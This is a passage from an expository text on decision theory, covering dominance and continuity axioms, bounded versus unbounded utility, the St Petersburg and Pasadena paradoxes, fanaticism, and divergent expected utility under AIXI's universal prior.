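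The rule also violates an axiom called *weak continuity*. A sequence of lotteries *converges weakly* to P if the average of every bounded continuous function under those lotteries approaches its average under P. Under weak continuity, a preference that holds along such a sequence cannot reverse in the limit. Fair draws from the n points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 converge weakly to the spinner as n grows, but the rule gives every such draw value 0 and the spinner value 1. Weak continuity is much stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity, which concerns only mixtures of two given lotteries. Weak continuity also requires a topology on the outcomes, to determine which functions are continuous.

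Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, object that weak continuity is mainly a technical condition and hard to justify as a requirement of rationality. For outcomes on a line, such as sums of money, they replace it with *stochastic dominance*, which requires that the agent not prefer lottery Q to lottery P if, for every amount t, P gives at least as high a chance as Q of winning at least t. On the set of all lotteries over an interval, this and the original conditions yield an expected utility. The utility function may have jumps, which weak continuity forbids.

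Delbaen and colleagues' result depends on which lotteries the agent ranks. They give the example of an agent that values a lottery over positive amounts by the limit, as t grows, of t² times the chance of winning at least t. They include only lotteries for which this limit exists and is finite. If the chance of winning at least t is 1/t² for every t above 1, the value is 1. Doubling every prize raises it to 4. Any lottery with a largest prize, including any sure amount, has value 0. The rule respects mixing and stochastic dominance, but it isn't an expected utility, because it depends only on how quickly the chances of ever larger prizes shrink.

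Stochastic dominance also requires a universally accepted ranking of outcomes, such as more money being better than less. Histories of the world have no such ranking. Fishburn's dominance axiom is more general because it uses only the agent's own ranking.

### Why utility may have to be bounded

The dominance axiom that gives us the integral also forces utility to be bounded if the agent ranks enough lotteries. Savage's seventh postulate is a slightly stronger dominance axiom. His agent ranks enough lotteries because an act can assign any outcome to any state, and the states can be divided into arbitrarily improbable events. Savage left open whether his axioms imply bounded utility, and Fishburn later proved that they do.

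Fishburn's proof for lotteries shows how this works. Suppose that utility has no upper limit. Then there are prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with u(xᵢ) ≥ 2ⁱ. Let L be a lottery that yields xᵢ with probability 1/2ⁱ, and let Tₙ be the lottery that remains if none of the first n prizes comes up, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each of the first n prizes adds at least 1 to the value of L, so

U(L) ≥ n + U(Tₙ)/2ⁿ.

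For any outcome y, every prize from some point on is better than y, so by dominance Tₙ is at least as good as y when n is large. Therefore U(L) ≥ n + u(y)/2ⁿ for every large n. The right-hand side grows without bound, so no real number can be the value of L. This contradicts the assumption that the agent's preferences give every lottery a value. A similar argument with ever worse prizes shows that utility also has a lower bound.

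One response is to question dominance for gambles of this kind. A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* first called the seventh postulate self-evident, then had doubts because of the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. If utility is proportional to money, the lottery's expected utility is infinite, so a ticket is better than any fixed sum, whether it costs $1 or $2. Every payout from the $1 ticket is then worse than holding the $2 ticket, so by dominance the agent must not prefer the $1 ticket. But the $1 ticket leaves the agent a dollar better off than the $2 ticket would, however the coin lands.

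Another response is to leave L out of the lotteries that the agent ranks. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms under which every lottery in the chosen set has a finite expected utility, even though some have infinitely many prizes and utility may be unbounded. Delbaen and colleagues choose the set using a *gauge function* ψ, which is at least 1 everywhere. They admit only lotteries under which ψ has a finite average, and the absolute value of utility then never exceeds some constant multiple of ψ. If ψ grows in proportion to money, utility may grow that fast too. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* changes Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility and argues that his theorem therefore gives no reason to think that utility must be bounded.

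The post is right that boundedness follows from a set of axioms together and isn't a requirement of rationality by itself. But if the lotteries are restricted to exclude L, an agent can't use its utility function to decide whether to accept L when someone offers it, even though the rules of L are simple enough to state in a sentence.

Weak continuity also implies bounded utility, which can be proved using only two-prize lotteries. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* discusses this difficulty in connection with a 1972 result by Jean-Michel Grandmont. Let one outcome have utility 0 and a better one utility 1. If utility has no upper limit, then for each n there is a prize worth more than 2ⁿ. Consider the lottery that yields this prize with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise the outcome worth 0. Its expected utility is above 1 for every n, so the agent prefers it to the outcome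 worth 1. But as n grows, these lotteries converge weakly to the outcome worth 0, because a prize with a tiny probability hardly affects the average of any bounded function. The agent prefers the outcome worth 1 to this limit, so the preference reverses, which weak continuity forbids.

This is awkward for economists, who often use unbounded utility functions such as the square root or logarithm of wealth. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* offers a weaker condition. The paper covers the outcome space with a sequence of growing closed sets and requires weak continuity only for lotteries whose prizes all lie within one of these sets. For lotteries with finitely many prizes, this condition and Independence hold exactly when the agent has a continuous utility function, which may be unbounded. In the example above, the ever larger prizes eventually fall outside each set,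 so the condition does not apply to the whole sequence.

### When are two streams of payoffs close?

Weak continuity does not specify which topology to use on the outcomes. The usual topology is an obvious choice for amounts of rain, but infinite streams of payoffs, such as the rewards of a reinforcement learner that never stops, have several natural topologies. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) quotes Lars-Gunnar Svensson, an economist who studied such streams in 1980, as writing that in infinite-dimensional spaces a continuity assumption also "reflects a value judgement".

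The *largest-gap distance* between two streams is the largest difference between their payoffs in any one period (or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that no difference exceeds). Under the *prefix distance*, two streams are close if they agree for a long time from the start. For example, the distance can be 1/2ⁿ if they first differ in period n. If one stream's payoffs are all 0 and another's are 0 except for a payoff of 1 in period n, their largest-gap distance is 1 for every n, but their prefix distance is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows.

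Here a preference is continuous if an agent that prefers stream x to stream y still does so after a small enough change to either one. Under the prefix distance, continuity requires the agent to be impatient. Suppose an agent prefers a single payoff of 1 today to no payoff at all. A stream that has no payoff for N periods and a payoff of 1 in every later period is very close to the stream with no payoffs if N is large. For some N, the agent must therefore prefer the single payoff of 1 today to receiving 1 in every period after N.

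The largest-gap distance allows impatience but does not require it. Ranking streams by their lowest payoff (or by the largest number below all their payoffs, if none is lowest) is continuous under this distance and treats all periods alike. Discounting is also continuous under it.

Brown and Lewis (1981), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, turned this connection between continuity and impatience into a definition. They called a preference *myopic* if an agent that prefers x to y still prefers x when any given stream of extra payoffs is added to y, as long as the extras start late enough. They then showed that the *Mackey topology* is the finest topology, within a standard class, in which every continuous preference is myopic. In this topology, two streams are near if the gap between them in each period is small after we multiply it by that period's weight, where the weights fall to zero over time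 but can do so as slowly as we like. Raut (1986), in *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces*, extended the result beyond streams with separate periods.

The *product topology* has fewer open sets, so continuity in it is a stronger condition on the agent's preferences. Two streams are near in this topology if their payoffs are close in each of the first n periods, for a large n. If payoffs come from a finite list, this is the topology of the prefix distance. Andrade and colleagues show that when payoffs can be arbitrarily large, a preference continuous in the product topology must be *eventually blind*, meaning that if the agent prefers x to y, there is a date such that no change to y's payoffs after it, however large, can reverse the preference.

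Ordinary discounting is myopic, but large enough payoffs can still outweigh an earlier one however late they arrive. Suppose a payoff in period t counts for 1/2ᵗ of its size. A payoff of 1 in period 1 is then worth 0.5, while a payoff of 600 in every period from period 11 onwards is worth 600/1024, or about 0.59, so the agent prefers to wait. Delaying the later payoffs by another ten periods reverses the preference, but making them a thousand times larger would reverse it again. Discounting becomes continuous in the product topology if no payoff can exceed 1, because everything after period n is then worth at most 1/2ⁿ.

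*Hyperopic topologies on l∞* studies the opposite attitude, in which agents value only the long run, and topologies in which every continuous preference reflects that attitude.

### Can an agent treat all times equally?

Equal treatment of times means that swapping the payoffs of two periods leaves a stream just as good as before. The Pareto condition, which is also attractive, requires that raising the payoff in any period without lowering another makes the stream better. Ranking streams by their lowest payoff violates the Pareto condition, because raising only a higher payoff doesn't improve a stream's rank.

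Under the prefix distance, the two conditions conflict. Equal treatment implies that a payoff of 1 in period n is as good as a payoff of 1 today, and the Pareto condition implies that a payoff of 1 today is better than no payoff. But as n grows, the stream with the late payoff gets arbitrarily close to the stream with no payoff. By continuity, the payoff today must then be better than the same payoff in period n for large n, contradicting equal treatment.

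In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), Diamond studied impatience under both the product topology and the largest-gap distance. Economists trace to this paper the result that no complete and transitive ranking can together satisfy equal treatment, the Pareto condition and continuity under the largest-gap distance.

We can prove it with two streams. Let r be a stream of every fraction between 0 and 1 whose denominator is a power of two (1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on). Let x be 1 followed by r, and let y be 0 followed by r. By the Pareto condition, x is better than y.

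We can rearrange four payoffs of y by putting 3/4 in the first period, 1/2 where 3/4 was, 1/4 where 1/2 was, and 0 where 1/4 was. The result differs from x by 1/4 in each of these four periods and nowhere else. A similar rearrangement of eight payoffs differs from x by 1/8 in eight periods, and continuing this way makes the largest gap as small as we like. By equal treatment, every rearranged stream is exactly as good as y. But these streams come arbitrarily close to x, which is better than y, so by continuity some of them must be better than y, contradicting equal treatment.

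The proof fails if we measure the distance between streams by the sum of their gaps. Four gaps of 1/4 add up to 1, and so do eight gaps of 1/8, so the rearranged streams never get closer to x. Svensson used a distance of this kind, capped at 1, and proved that some complete ranking satisfies equal treatment, the Pareto condition and continuity. His proof doesn't give a formula for the ranking.

| Streams are near if | Does continuity require impatience? | Is equal treatment compatible with continuity and the Pareto condition? |
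|---|---|---|
| they agree for a long time | Yes | No |
| their largest gap is small | No | No |
| the sum of their gaps is small | No | Yes |

The product topology is convenient for proving theorems because, when each period's payoffs lie in a fixed closed range, every continuous preference has a best payoff stream. But this convenience gives an agent no reason to care less about distant payoffs.

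## Unbounded utilities and expectations that do not converge

If utility is unbounded and the agent ranks every lottery, including those with infinitely many prizes, some lotteries have infinite or undefined expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of two totals, one adding up probability times utility over the outcomes with positive utility and the other doing the same over the outcomes with negative utility. The sum is finite if both totals are finite, plus or minus infinity if only one is infinite, and undefined if both are infinite, because ∞ − ∞ has no value. Moving the zero point of the utility scale does not change which totals are infinite, because it changes each total by no more than the size of the move.

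### An infinite expectation

The St Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so every n adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. Yet half of all games pay $2, and fifteen in sixteen pay $16 or less.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) ask what a ticket for this game is worth to Lin, who values every dollar equally. She also prefers any option that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. A shortened game that pays nothing unless heads comes up within n tosses is worth n dollars to her. She therefore prefers the full game to every shortened one, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum.

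The ticket can't have infinite value to Lin either, because the game always pays a finite sum (the chance that heads never comes up is zero). If she values something above every finite sum, such as true love, she does better by keeping it than by swapping it for the ticket, however the coin lands. So no prize is worth exactly as much to her as the ticket. Adding infinite numbers to the utility scale doesn't help, because each new number would be either too high or too low.

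### A sum that depends on its order

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced a game with a different problem, the Pasadena game. The coin is the same, but the player receives 2ⁿ/n dollars if the first heads comes on an odd toss n, and pays 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results in order of n gives

S = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

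The first four terms of S add up to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − 2(1/2 + 1/4). The subtracted part equals 1 + 1/2, which leaves 1/3 + 1/4. In the same way, the first 2m terms add up to 1/(m+1) + 1/(m+2) + … + 1/(2m). As m grows, this sum approaches the area under 1/x between 1 and 2, so S is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Now write half of S underneath, spaced out with zeros:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
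| S | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 | 1/7 | −1/8 |
| S/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/7 | −1/4 |

The bottom row adds up to 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. Its nonzero terms are the terms of S, each appearing once, but with two gains before every loss. The same game therefore appears to be worth 69 cents or $1.04, depending on the order we list its outcomes in.

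Other orders can give any total we like. To reach 2, we add gains until the total passes 2, which takes eight terms, then add the loss of 1/2. We add more gains until the total passes 2 again, then add the loss of 1/4, and so on. The remaining gains can always bring the total back above 2 because 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … is infinite, and the total converges to 2 because the terms shrink to zero.

The Altadena game, also due to Nover and Hájek, pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so it is obviously better. But an agent cannot rank the two games by expected value, because neither has one. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, cite a result by Terrence Fine that the usual axioms even allow an agent to prefer the Pasadena game.

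### Does the game have a natural order?

The order of the tosses is a less obvious choice than it seems. The player cares about the money, and the number of tosses matters only because it determines the payoff. A wheel of fortune with slices covering 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its rim could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and its maker could arrange the slices in any order. Listing outcomes in another order only relabels them, and relabelling doesn't change an ordinary expected utility.

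Sometimes the order of the outcomes is part of what we are valuing. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, argue that when good and bad things happen at different times, we should add them up in a way that respects their order in time. If someone tosses the Pasadena coin once a day and makes any payment a second after the toss, their method gives ln 2. But if the tosses speed up so that all of them fit into an hour, and any payment comes at the end of the next hour, then every possible payoff falls at the same moment and time provides no order.

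Lauwers and Vallentyne allow every order of addition when value belongs to things with neither an order nor distances between them, such as people, and they accept that the total is completely indeterminate. The possible outcomes of a choice often lack an order and distances too. They are alternatives, only one of which will happen, so none comes before another. If the outcomes are whole histories of the world, the agent's utilities and probabilities don't put them in a sequence.

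Lauwers and Vallentyne try to base the order of summation on the outcomes' probabilities and payoffs. They plot each outcome as a point whose coordinates are its probability and its payoff, and add up the values inside a region that grows to cover the whole plot. The region must have no gaps and must stay symmetrical. For the Pasadena game, every such region gives ln 2.

A small change to the game removes this agreement. The half chance of $2 becomes a quarter chance of $1.99 and a quarter chance of $2.01, and the other gains are split into increasing numbers of nearly equal prizes with smaller and smaller probabilities. A region that grows by including larger payoffs still gives ln 2, but one that must also grow to include less probable outcomes gives half of ln 2, because it reaches the gains later. So the method's result can depend on differences of a cent between prizes. The method also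 requires a metric on pairs of probabilities and payoffs, which the agent's preferences do not supply.

*Putting Expectations in Order* argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, but it also describes an Alternating St Petersburg game, which has no expected value even when the order is fixed. The St Petersburg payoffs are alternately gains and losses, so the terms of the expectation are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Adding them in the order of the tosses gives a running total that switches between 1 and 0 forever.

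### A ticket that loses money for certain

An agent could perhaps live without an expected value for every lottery, provided that its preferences were otherwise sensible. Russell and Isaacs argue that Lin's are not. She owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for ticket B, which is for the same game with a different coin, and to add $100. The return journey costs $50. Lin prefers B with a profit of $50 to A, so she sets off. (If she didn't, the same story would work with the tickets exchanged.)

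At the stranger's door, Lin learns that ticket B has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she won't give it up for $116. She goes home with ticket A and $50 less than she started with. She would have made the same decision whatever B had paid, so she could have known beforehand that she would waste the fare.

Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into countably many events, each with positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall, and if B is also better given at least one event, it is better overall. Savage's Sure Thing Principle is the same rule for finitely many events. Whatever either ticket turns out to pay, Lin would rather have the other one, unplayed. The countable principle would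 therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting Savage's principle, the finite version, also support the countable one. An agent that violates either principle can end up with a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another it could have followed. Such an agent will also sometimes pay to avoid information, or reject the advice of a better-informed friend who shares its goals and initial beliefs. These faults don't depend on how many answers a question has. Some philosophers deny that rationality constrains sequences of choices made at different times, but that objection applies equally to the argument for Savage's principle.

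For lotteries, the corresponding principle is Countable Independence. If we replace each part of a mixture with something at least as good, the new mixture must be at least as good as the old one, and it must be better if some part with positive probability improves. This leads to a contradiction for the St Petersburg ticket, which is better than every prize it can yield. The ticket is a mixture of its prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also equivalent to a mixture of copies of itself with the same probabilities, since every outcome of that mixture is the same ticket. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so Countable Independence implies that the ticket is better than itself.

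### A contradiction without utilities

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, derives a similar contradiction in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). His argument does not assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. It uses three conditions, the second of which appears here in the form that the proof needs:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
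- Unbounded Utilities: there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that the agent prefers an even chance of x₀ or x₁ to x₀, and an even chance of x₀ or the next outcome in the list to each later one.
- Dominance: if lottery Bᵢ is better than lottery Aᵢ for every i, a mixture of the B lotteries is better than the mixture of the A lotteries with the same probabilities.

For example, xₙ could be 3ⁿ extra years of good life, with x₀ as no extra years, for someone who values every year equally. Let L be the lottery that gives x₀ with probability 1/2, x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Compare two mixtures:

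| Probability | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x₀ | even chance of x₀ or x₁ |
| 1/4 | x₁ | even chance of x₀ or x₂ |
| 1/8 | x₂ | even chance of x₀ or x₃ |
| … | … | … |

The first mixture is L. In the second, x₁ has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, x₂ has probability 1/8, and so on, while x₀ has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The second mixture is therefore also L. But in every row the second entry is better than the first, so by Dominance L is better than L, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

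If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, even a weaker principle leads to a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than some outcome is not better than that outcome, and that a mixture of lotteries that are all better is not worse. Suppose the payoffs are 3, −9, 27, −81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The payoffs multiplied by their probabilities are 1.5, −2.25, 3.38, −5.06, 7.59 and so on. If we group each gain with the loss after it, every group is worse than nothing. If we set the first gain aside and group each loss with the gain after it, every group is better than nothing. These opposite results come from grouping the terms differently, whereas in the Pasadena game the total changes when the terms are reordered.

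Several readers objected that Christiano assumes preferences over every possible probability distribution. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume preferences only over finite mixtures, and unbounded utility causes no problem if extreme outcomes are improbable enough. (The universal prior does not make them improbable enough, as the next section explains.) Christiano replied that his own beliefs about how many happy people there might be already give an infinite expected number. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities take the more drastic step of no longer using probability distributions over outcomes to describe uncertainty.

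### Bounded utility and its price

The easiest way to avoid these problems is to bound utility. Suppose someone values each dollar equally up to 2²⁰ dollars, about a million, and places no value on money beyond that. The first twenty results of the St Petersburg game each add 1 to its expected utility, and all later results together add 1 more, so a ticket is worth $21. Doubling the limit raises this by only a dollar. Sprenger and Heesen acknowledge that the price of the game then depends on the player's utility function.

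The drawback is that near the bound, the agent can give up large gains to avoid small risks. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving a billion lives has utility 0.9990, and saving ten billion has utility 0.9999. A gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten billion and a 0.1 per cent chance of saving nobody has expected utility 0.9989, so the agent prefers to save one billion for certain.

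Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call this kind of caution *timidity*, and they argue that it is hard to avoid. Suppose the agent can save one life for certain, and may repeatedly accept a swap that multiplies the number of lives by ten but multiplies the probability of saving them by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good bargain, but after 10,000 swaps the agent has only about one chance in 22,000 of saving anyone, and further swaps can make the chance as small as we like. If the agent accepts every swap and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer the last gamble to saving one life for certain. An agent that refuses any of the swaps is timid, and the agent with the bounded utility function refuses the tenth, from a billion lives to ten billion.

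Russell and Isaacs discuss a version of the problem by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which the prize is a thousand years of happiness starting at some future date. If utility is bounded and a Snickers bar today always adds the same amount to it, the agent should prefer the bar when that date is distant enough. Russell and Isaacs also quote the case of Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem reasonable, but no bounded utility function fits them.

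Countable Independence requires less than ordinary boundedness. Russell and Isaacs prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, it is equivalent to ordinary Independence together with a condition called *Limitedness*. Limitedness rules out any infinite sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. It still allows some goods to be infinitely better than others. The delivery robot in the previous section, which always puts safety before speed, satisfies Limitedness if it compares expected safety first and uses expected speed only to break ties.

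In general, such preferences need a list of bounded utilities, compared in order of importance. The list may continue forever towards less important goods, but not towards more important ones. An agent may therefore put today's happiness before any amount of tomorrow's, tomorrow's before any amount of the next day's, and so on forever, but it may not endlessly put each day's happiness before any amount of the previous day's. This doesn't help Methuselah, who doesn't regard any number of years as infinitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences reasonable and their own argument strong, and say they are not sure what to think.

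### Repeated play and state-by-state comparison

Those who want to keep unbounded utilities have looked for a substitute for the missing expectations. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposes to value a game by its average payoff over many plays. A number μ is the game's *weak expectation* if, for any positive margin, the probability that the average payoff lies within that margin of μ approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2 and the Altadena game has one of 1 + ln 2, so this method ranks them correctly. When an ordinary expectation exists, the weak expectation equals it.

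The St Petersburg game has no weak expectation, since its average payoff tends to keep growing. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, which means that the average payoff is very likely to be near ln 2 after any given large number of plays. But if play continues forever, the average is certain to swing arbitrarily far in both directions.

Sprenger and Heesen object that the argument ignores a set of very improbable results, and that the choice of this set is arbitrary. The average of many Pasadena games has an infinite expectation if we ignore a few results with enormous losses, and an expectation of minus infinity if we ignore a few with enormous gains. Ignoring gains and losses evenly gives ln 2, but the theory provides no independent reason to do so. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to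 the value of a single play.

Sprenger and Heesen also prove a result in favour of weak expectations. Suppose several agents have different utility functions for money, all bounded, continuous and increasing. They may disagree about the price of a single Pasadena game. But as the number of plays grows, the price each would put on the average payoff approaches ln 2, the game's weak expectation. If utility is bounded, the weak expectation is therefore the right price for the average of a long series.

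Mark Colyvan's *relative expectation theory* compares two options by subtracting one option's payoff from the other's in each state of the world, then taking the expectation of the differences. The Altadena game pays exactly $1 more than the Pasadena game in every state, so it is better by $1, although neither game has an expectation of its own.

Colyvan's theory can't rank two options when the difference between their payoffs has no expectation. Let Z be the payoff of a St Petersburg game, and toss one extra coin. On heads, ticket X pays twice Z and ticket Y pays $2. On tails, X pays $2 and Y pays twice Z. Each ticket has an even chance of paying $2 or a doubled St Petersburg payoff, so each has the same probability of every payoff as the original game. But when we subtract Y's payoff from X's, the gains and the losses both have infinite expectation, so the theory doesn't rank the two tickets.

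Russell and Isaacs mention a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that, given a few modest assumptions, an agent with unbounded utilities cannot base its preferences only on the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, tickets X, Y and Z have the same probabilities, but X and Y together always pay $2 more than twice Z. An agent that gives all three tickets the same price, and values a pair at the sum of their prices, would swap X and Y for two tickets that each pay Z, and lose $2 for certain.

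### Unranked options and ignored probabilities

Another response is to let preferences be incomplete. For example, an agent might refuse to compare any two lotteries with infinite expectations. It must then reject Christiano's Dominance condition, so if its prospects already have infinite expected value, it oddly does not prefer to get an extra dollar in every possible outcome, or to double the probability of every good outcome. Christiano adds that a realistic agent with unbounded utilities should give positive probability to encountering a St Petersburg game. All of its options may then have infinite expectations, and it would have no reason to choose one over another.

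A more careful agent could leave fewer pairs unranked. For example, it might compare options that differ by a fixed amount in every state, and so prefer the Altadena game. But if it prefers a St Petersburg ticket to every finite sum, it would still have to give up the Countable Sure Thing Principle, because the contradiction over Lin's two tickets does not depend on completeness.

Replacing expected value with another decision rule is not enough either. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) study a conflict between two principles that arises when there may be infinitely many people and infinitely many ways the world might be. The first principle is that whatever is better for everyone is better overall, and the second is that an option sure to turn out better is better. They show that the conflict affects many theories of how to combine people's interests besides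 utilitarianism, and many decision theories besides expected value theory.

Ignoring very small probabilities, as many people would prefer to do and as we all do when we cross a road, can make an agent's preferences reverse. Suppose an agent ignores anything less likely than one in a million. It would pay $100 for a ticket with a 1.5 in a million chance of winning $10 billion. Now suppose that a fair coin first decides whether the sale goes ahead. Before the toss, the chance of winning is 0.75 in a million, so the agent would not pay even a cent to have the sale depend on the coin. But once the coin had come up in favour of the sale, it would pay $100. Christiano regards such reversals as more bizarre than bounded utility, since they violate Dominance even for finite mixtures.

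The effect of the threshold also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If an agent thought all configurations of the twenty light switches in the earlier office example were equally likely, each would have a probability of just under one in a million, and the agent would ignore every outcome. If it described each outcome only by the number of lights that are on, "exactly ten on" would have a probability of 17.6 per cent. To ignore small probabilities, an agent therefore needs a privileged way to divide up the outcome space, or a rule that applies to utilities instead of individual outcomes.

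### Accepting fanaticism

*Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than any ordinary good. Russell's definition in *On two arguments for fanaticism* also covers harm: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. An agent that maximises expected utility is fanatical if its utilities are unbounded in both directions. For any guaranteed good with utility u and any positive probability p, however small, some prize has a utility greater than u/p, so the agent prefers a chance p of that prize, with nothing otherwise, to the guaranteed good.

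Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), partly with an argument from small trade-offs like the swaps above. If a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight reduction in its probability, then transitivity leads to fanaticism. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must say where the trade-offs stop being worthwhile, or give up transitivity. Russell examines how fanaticism relates to *separability* principles, according to which we can compare options without considering things our choice does not affect.

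Fanaticism has consequences that most people find absurd. Sprenger and Heesen cite the economist Robert Aumann, who observed that no rational person would exchange a long and happy life for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better if they would otherwise lose everything they value. Russell and Isaacs don't put much weight on such reactions, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no more than those asked about saving 2,000. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about enormous prizes, but it doesn't show that Aumann's gamble is a good one.

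Accepting fanaticism doesn't remove the contradictions either. An agent can avoid them by considering only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but Christiano doubts that it can always do this. Suppose that each decision a child might face in life has finitely many possible outcomes, but that there is no limit to the number of different decisions the child might face. When the parents decide how to raise the child, they influence what the child would do in each case, so their own decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

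## Expected utility for an agent that considers every computable world

Unbounded utilities need not cause problems if extreme outcomes are improbable enough, but the prior in one well-known model of an ideal learning agent makes them far too probable.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a model of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate. After each action, AIXI receives a percept, which contains an observation and a reward. Its *universal prior* gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. As percepts arrive, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced different ones, and it follows the policy with the highest expected total reward over the remaining programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments.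 No computer can run AIXI. Its prior also depends on the language the programs are written in, which is why *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls AIXI a relative theory.

AIXI's expected utility exists as long as its total reward has a limit, which bounded rewards and discounting ensure. The mathematician Peter de Blanc studied agents with a similar prior but an unbounded utility function. He proved that if the utility function is also computable, no policy has a finite expected utility.

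### Why the sum diverges

Suppose that a computer can calculate the utility of any world and that utility has no upper limit. For every number n, there is a program that searches through possible worlds until it finds one with utility above n², then simulates that world. These programs differ only in the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the rest of the program takes C bits, its weight is about

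2^−(C + log₂ n) = 2^−C / n.

Multiplying this by a utility of more than n² gives more than 2^−C · n. Going from n = 1 to n = 1,000,000 adds about 20 bits to the program and divides its weight by about a million, but the utility is now above a million million. The terms of the expected utility therefore grow without limit, and their sum cannot converge. C may be enormous, but it is the same for every n. (The program must also mark where the number n ends, which takes a few more bits but not enough to stop the growth.)

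This argument assumes that a program's weight halves with every additional bit. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved a theorem that covers many other priors. It requires the agent to give positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data. It also requires a computable function that takes the number of a hypothesis's program and returns a positive lower bound on that hypothesis's probability.

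For example, we could list all programs in order of length and give program number i the weight 2^−i. Adding log₂ n bits to a program multiplies its position in the list by about n. The program that looks for a utility above n² then has a weight of about 2^−cn for some constant c, so n² times this weight shrinks to zero as n grows. Looking for a utility above 2^(n²) instead would make the terms grow again, but another prior could shrink even faster. De Blanc therefore needed utilities that grow faster than the lower bound of any such prior shrinks.

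### The busy-beaver step

In the 2007 version, the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. The agent's utility depends on the output.

Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the input k, ignoring programs that never finish. This is a variant of the *busy beaver* function, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. To prove this, suppose it exceeds some computable function only finitely often. Adding a large enough constant to that function gives a computable function F that is always greater than B. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program that computes its own number p in the list and returns F(p). Since this program is among the first p programs, B(p) ≥ F(p), which contradicts the choice of F.

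De Blanc turns each program n that finishes on k into a hypothesis G(n) about the environment. For inputs the agent has already tried, G(n) returns the outputs the agent saw. For any other input, G(n) runs program n on k, then returns the first number whose utility is at least as large as the result. (If utility is unbounded only below, the same construction works with the absolute value of utility.) G(n) fits all the agent's data, so its probability is positive.

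Let q(j) be the largest value of 1 divided by the lower bound on the probability of G(n), for n up to j. q is computable because it uses only the computable lower bound and the recipe for constructing G(n). B(j) is therefore at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, the program with the largest output among the first j corresponds to a hypothesis with utility at least B(j) and probability at least 1/q(j), which contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. The expected utility is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it does not converge.

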